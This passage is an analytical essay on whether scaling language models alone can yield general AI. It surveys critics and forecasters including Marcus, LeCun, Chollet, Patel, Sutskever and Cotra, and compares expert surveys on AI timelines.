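Most people are probably persuaded by the record of pessimistic predictions that failed. GPT-3's failure at comparing word meanings looked like a limit of models that read from left to right, until PaLM did better with the same design and more compute. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet designed to resist the methods behind language models, rose from 5% to 98% in about two years. The forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and that they would produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning but led to little. The claim that it would lead to little was clearly wrong by the time models were winning at olympiad mathematics.

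The optimists' forecasts did better, though not uniformly. In May 2022, Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, guessed that automated mathematics might be close to a sudden improvement, and that PaLM's 540 billion parameters would be the peak for dense models. He was right about mathematics, and Meta's later Llama 3.1 was smaller than PaLM. But he also expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and ChatGPT was released six months later. Some doubters inside the industry have changed their minds too. *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes Samuel Albanie, who watched publicly sceptical colleagues quietly start working with these systems in 2025. This is an anecdote, but those colleagues had reasons to resist changing their minds.

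How much this record supports the premise depends on what closed each gap. More pretraining was enough for word meanings, but closing the gaps on ARC-AGI-1 and olympiad mathematics took models that developers had trained to reason at length. The record is therefore better evidence that developers will close the next gap than that scale will. It also consists mostly of tasks that a computer can grade, which are the easiest to train on, so it may be weaker evidence about the abilities that remain.

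### Rules, world models and new problems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made much the same objection since the 1990s. In one early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end. A person would infer that the output equals the input, but the network had learned about each position only from the values it had seen there. Marcus expects the same weakness to keep language models unreliable on problems that differ enough from their training text. He proposes combining networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

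To close this gap, a model would have to apply a rule as accurately to long or unfamiliar cases as to short and familiar ones. Current models get closer by writing out their reasoning, which lets them add up much longer lists, but they still make errors. They can also write and run a short program, which makes the arithmetic exact. In 2025 Marcus counted this as a vindication, since the program is the symbolic part he had asked for. If he is right, models did need something besides scale, but developers could supply it fairly easily by letting them run programs.

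Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a *world model*, a way of predicting what their actions would lead to. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that predicts the outcomes of possible actions in an abstract form, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. It then searches for the series of actions with the best predicted outcome. A language model that writes one token after another has no separate step for predicting and comparing outcomes.

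LeCun has also argued that long answers are bound to go wrong, because even a small chance of error per token compounds. This assumes that the model never recovers, but models that reason before answering often detect a mistake and start again. His point about planning is stronger. A convincing test would be whether a robot can do a job with many steps in a house it has never seen, without training on similar houses. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of this, because the player has to find out how each game responds before it can plan. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness suggests that a system built on a language model can do some of it. But the games are simple, and their pieces don't slip, break or spill as objects in a house can.

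Chollet thinks that pretrained models mostly store and reapply solution patterns from their training, so they struggle with problems that need new ones. He designed ARC-AGI-1, and he conceded that o3's 2024 result on it was a genuine breakthrough. He also proposed that the gap between AI and people will have closed when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Judged by results with the Standard harness, ARC-AGI-3 still contained such tasks in September 2026, but the 99.9% score with OpenAI's own features suggests that its designers will soon need to find harder ones.

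### Learning on the job

In recent years, the most persuasive candidate for the missing ingredient has been *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving from experience after training has ended. Patel (2025) came to this view after spending more than a hundred hours trying to use models to edit transcripts and pick clips for his podcast. He rated them 5 out of 10 at these tasks, which should have suited them perfectly. A model's suggestions improved when he corrected it several times in one session, but the improvement was lost when the next session began, whereas a human editor would have learned his taste within months.

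He compares the situation to teaching the saxophone by letter. A student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. Written notes work better for programming, where most of what matters is already text. Even there, Patel found that a model would undo a hard-won improvement because the summary of the earlier session had left out the reason for it.

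Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply that learning on the job matters but denied that current methods rule it out. A person at work notices that something went well or badly and adjusts, and reinforcement learning does roughly the same. Models are worse than people at judging their own work reliably and at learning a lot from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He thought some additional training on Patel's own examples would probably solve the podcast problem, but that nobody had yet made this an easy product to use. He added that in many jobs, models fail for other reasons, such as getting confused, before learning on the job becomes the limit.

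Their disagreement is partly about degree, but the gap between children and models is very large. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children have heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many.

Scale helps a little with this, because larger models learn more from the same text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with infinitely many parameters would need about 190 billion tokens to reach Chinchilla's loss, compared with the 1.4 trillion that Chinchilla used. That is about a seventh as much text, but still well over a thousand times what a child hears. The formula is unreliable at such extremes, and Chinchilla learned far more facts than any child. Even so, it is hard to believe that more parameters alone would close a gap this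 large.

LeCun has pointed out that children also take in data through their eyes. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes per second. That is about 50 times the text used for the largest models of 2024. But most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, and children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so vision can't fully explain how children learn these skills.

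Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the scaling of language models at OpenAI, now considers poor *generalisation* the fundamental problem, meaning that models apply too little of what they learn to new situations. In an interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models are like an extreme version of the first. He suspects that developers unintentionally make this worse by designing their reinforcement-learning tasks to resemble the benchmarks.

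Evolution might explain why people learn so efficiently, since it has had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He infers that people have a better general learning method. His inference is plausible but uncertain, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as judging quantities and following a sequence of steps.

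Patel gave dates for two milestones in closing the gap. He would bet at even odds that an AI system will be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing missing receipts by email, and that one will be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid progress, replied that he would put the second date at the end of 2028, because he expects AI systems to speed up the research. He imagines developers training systems further on data from real work every week, and later every day.

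The evidence on how well current systems keep learning is thin. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. Gwern predicted in 2022 that lifelong learning would "just happen" once developers trained large models continuously. He later added that research still supported this but nobody was using the approach in practice. The software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 to 99.9% manages what stays in the model's context during a game, which is closer to taking notes than to learning.

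In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected AI companies to release something called continual learning within a year and human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years. He also argued that companies were wasting money on specially built practice environments, which teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, general AI isn't close. But the spending could make sense even if models will soon learn on the job. A company can run millions of copies of a model it has trained, so teaching it spreadsheets once may be cheaper than having each copy learn them separately. That doesn't work for knowledge that exists in only one office, such as what a particular editor likes, and a great deal of paid work depends on such knowledge.

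### Comparing models with the brain

In 2021 people often tried to settle the question by comparing sizes. Julien Simon's post for Hugging Face compared MT-NLG with the brain, which has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If a parameter corresponds to a synapse, MT-NLG was about 190 times too small. Simon meant this as a reason to stop, because he doubted that building brain-sized language models was a sensible long-term plan, while others took the brain's size as a target.

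A model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off. At Chinchilla's ratio, a dense model of that size needs 2 quadrillion tokens, four times the text on the indexed web, and 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, six times the largest run that Sevilla and colleagues thought feasible by 2030. Comparing parameters to synapses is also weak, because a synapse is a living structure that changes over time, not a single number. Parameter counts are a poor guide even when comparing language models with one another.

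Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a much more careful comparison in her 2020 draft report on *biological anchors*, using computation instead of parts. She asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative" system, one with an effect on the world like that of the Industrial Revolution. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated the brain's computation at roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, with 10¹⁵ as a central figure. Cotra used this work to derive several estimates of the compute needed to train such a system.

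The lowest estimate assumes that training takes as much computation as a brain does in growing to adulthood. About 30 years is 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second the total is 10²⁴ operations. The highest counts the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between. These assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and use the scaling of existing networks to work out how many training examples it needs. They depend heavily on whether one example is a second of activity or a project of several years, because longer examples require more computation.

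Cotra then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and spending would grow. She estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she revised that date to about 2040.

Cotra's lowest estimate offers a check on the fifth premise, because MT-NLG nearly reached it. Training MT-NLG took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 childhoods' worth of computation. Even if the brain does 10¹⁷ operations per second, Grok 4's training used five times as much computation as a person uses in 30 years. Cotra didn't expect so little compute to be enough, and gave this estimate little weight. If the brain figures are roughly right, present models have enough computation but lack either whatever evolution put into the brain or a learning method that is just as good. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little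 to list the brain's 100 trillion connections, so much of what evolution supplied must be general rules for wiring and learning. Greenblatt concludes that if someone found a method as efficient as the brain's in both data and computation, existing computers could train a vastly superhuman system almost at once.

The best-known critic of Cotra's approach is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s. He argued in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that you can't infer how much one needs from how much the other uses, just as you can't work out from a bird's energy use when people will build an aeroplane. He cited Hans Moravec, who used reasoning similar to Cotra's in 1988 to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Gwern also cites Moravec, but as a forecaster whose predictions of insect-level systems in the 2010s and nearly human ones in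 the 2020s were holding up. Both readings are possible because Moravec predicted the hardware fairly well, and people disagree about what else he predicted.

One forum reader discussing MT-NLG argued that evolution was unlikely to have let the brain waste computation. Another disagreed, citing *backpropagation*, the procedure that calculates gradients by working out how every parameter in the network contributed to an error. A synapse, by contrast, can respond only to signals that physically reach it. He suggested that this advantage might amount to a factor of a hundred. When others pressed him, he called all arguments of this kind terrible and said the hundred was a placeholder for something that most comparisons ignore.

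His uncertainty was reasonable, and the evidence since then suggests treating efficiency with computation and efficiency with data as separate questions. Backpropagation may well produce more learning per operation than the brain does, but the models trained with it learn far less from each example. Extra computation can make up for that only while there are enough examples.

### Scale and a few more ideas

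Many people who know the field well fall between the two camps and think scale is necessary but not sufficient. In 2020, Gwern called an early version of this view the *weak scaling hypothesis* and attributed it to DeepMind. On this view, researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each major brain function, such as long-term memory or planning, and each algorithm will then need a great deal of compute.

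Sutskever now holds a similar view. He calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks that research matters more again, "just with big computers". He told Patel that a hundred times the scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He clarified that current methods would keep bringing improvements while "something important" stayed missing, after some people took him to mean that progress was over (The Decoder, 2025). He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company is betting on new ideas and has raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals.

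Sutskever supported this claim by pointing to how little hardware past breakthroughs used. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became important only because researchers kept testing it at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. The work of Gundlach and colleagues fits both points, since the transformer took little compute to invent but its advantage over older networks grew with compute.

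This position fits the record since 2021 best. Reasoning models needed a new training method, and that method works much better on a strong pretrained model. But "a few ideas" is very hard to refute, because if general AI hasn't arrived after five more inventions, someone can still say that a sixth is missing. The position also doesn't predict when general AI will arrive. More than a year and a half passed between GPT-4 and o1, although the basic idea of rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems now looks simple. Nobody knows whether continual learning is an easier problem or a much harder one.

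### What experts say

The survey cited most often against the fifth premise comes from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which includes a chapter on general AI. As van der Weij noted, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI. Landymore called the result a resounding rebuff to the technology industry. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. According to The Decoder, 53% were in North America.

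The question covered "current AI approaches", not only language models or pretraining, but respondents had to decide for themselves how different a method must be before it stops being current. Two people who both expect a new version of reinforcement learning to solve continual learning could answer differently if only one of them counts that version as current. The sample also leans towards academics, who know the open problems well but rarely get to train the largest models. The question had no date, so someone who answered "no" could expect general AI in five years or in a hundred.

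In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, when general AI would arrive, without specifying how it would be built. To qualify, a system had to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported that the experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that general AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

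The wording of the question made a large difference to forecasts in a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In late 2023, the group asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals when machines, without human help, could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, even though the two questions should be nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

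These answers don't conflict, because no survey question covered both whether scale is enough and when general AI will arrive. Patel would presumably be among the 76%, since he sees no obvious way to add continual learning to current models. Yet he gives even odds that a system will be able to learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032, about 18 years before the median date given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.
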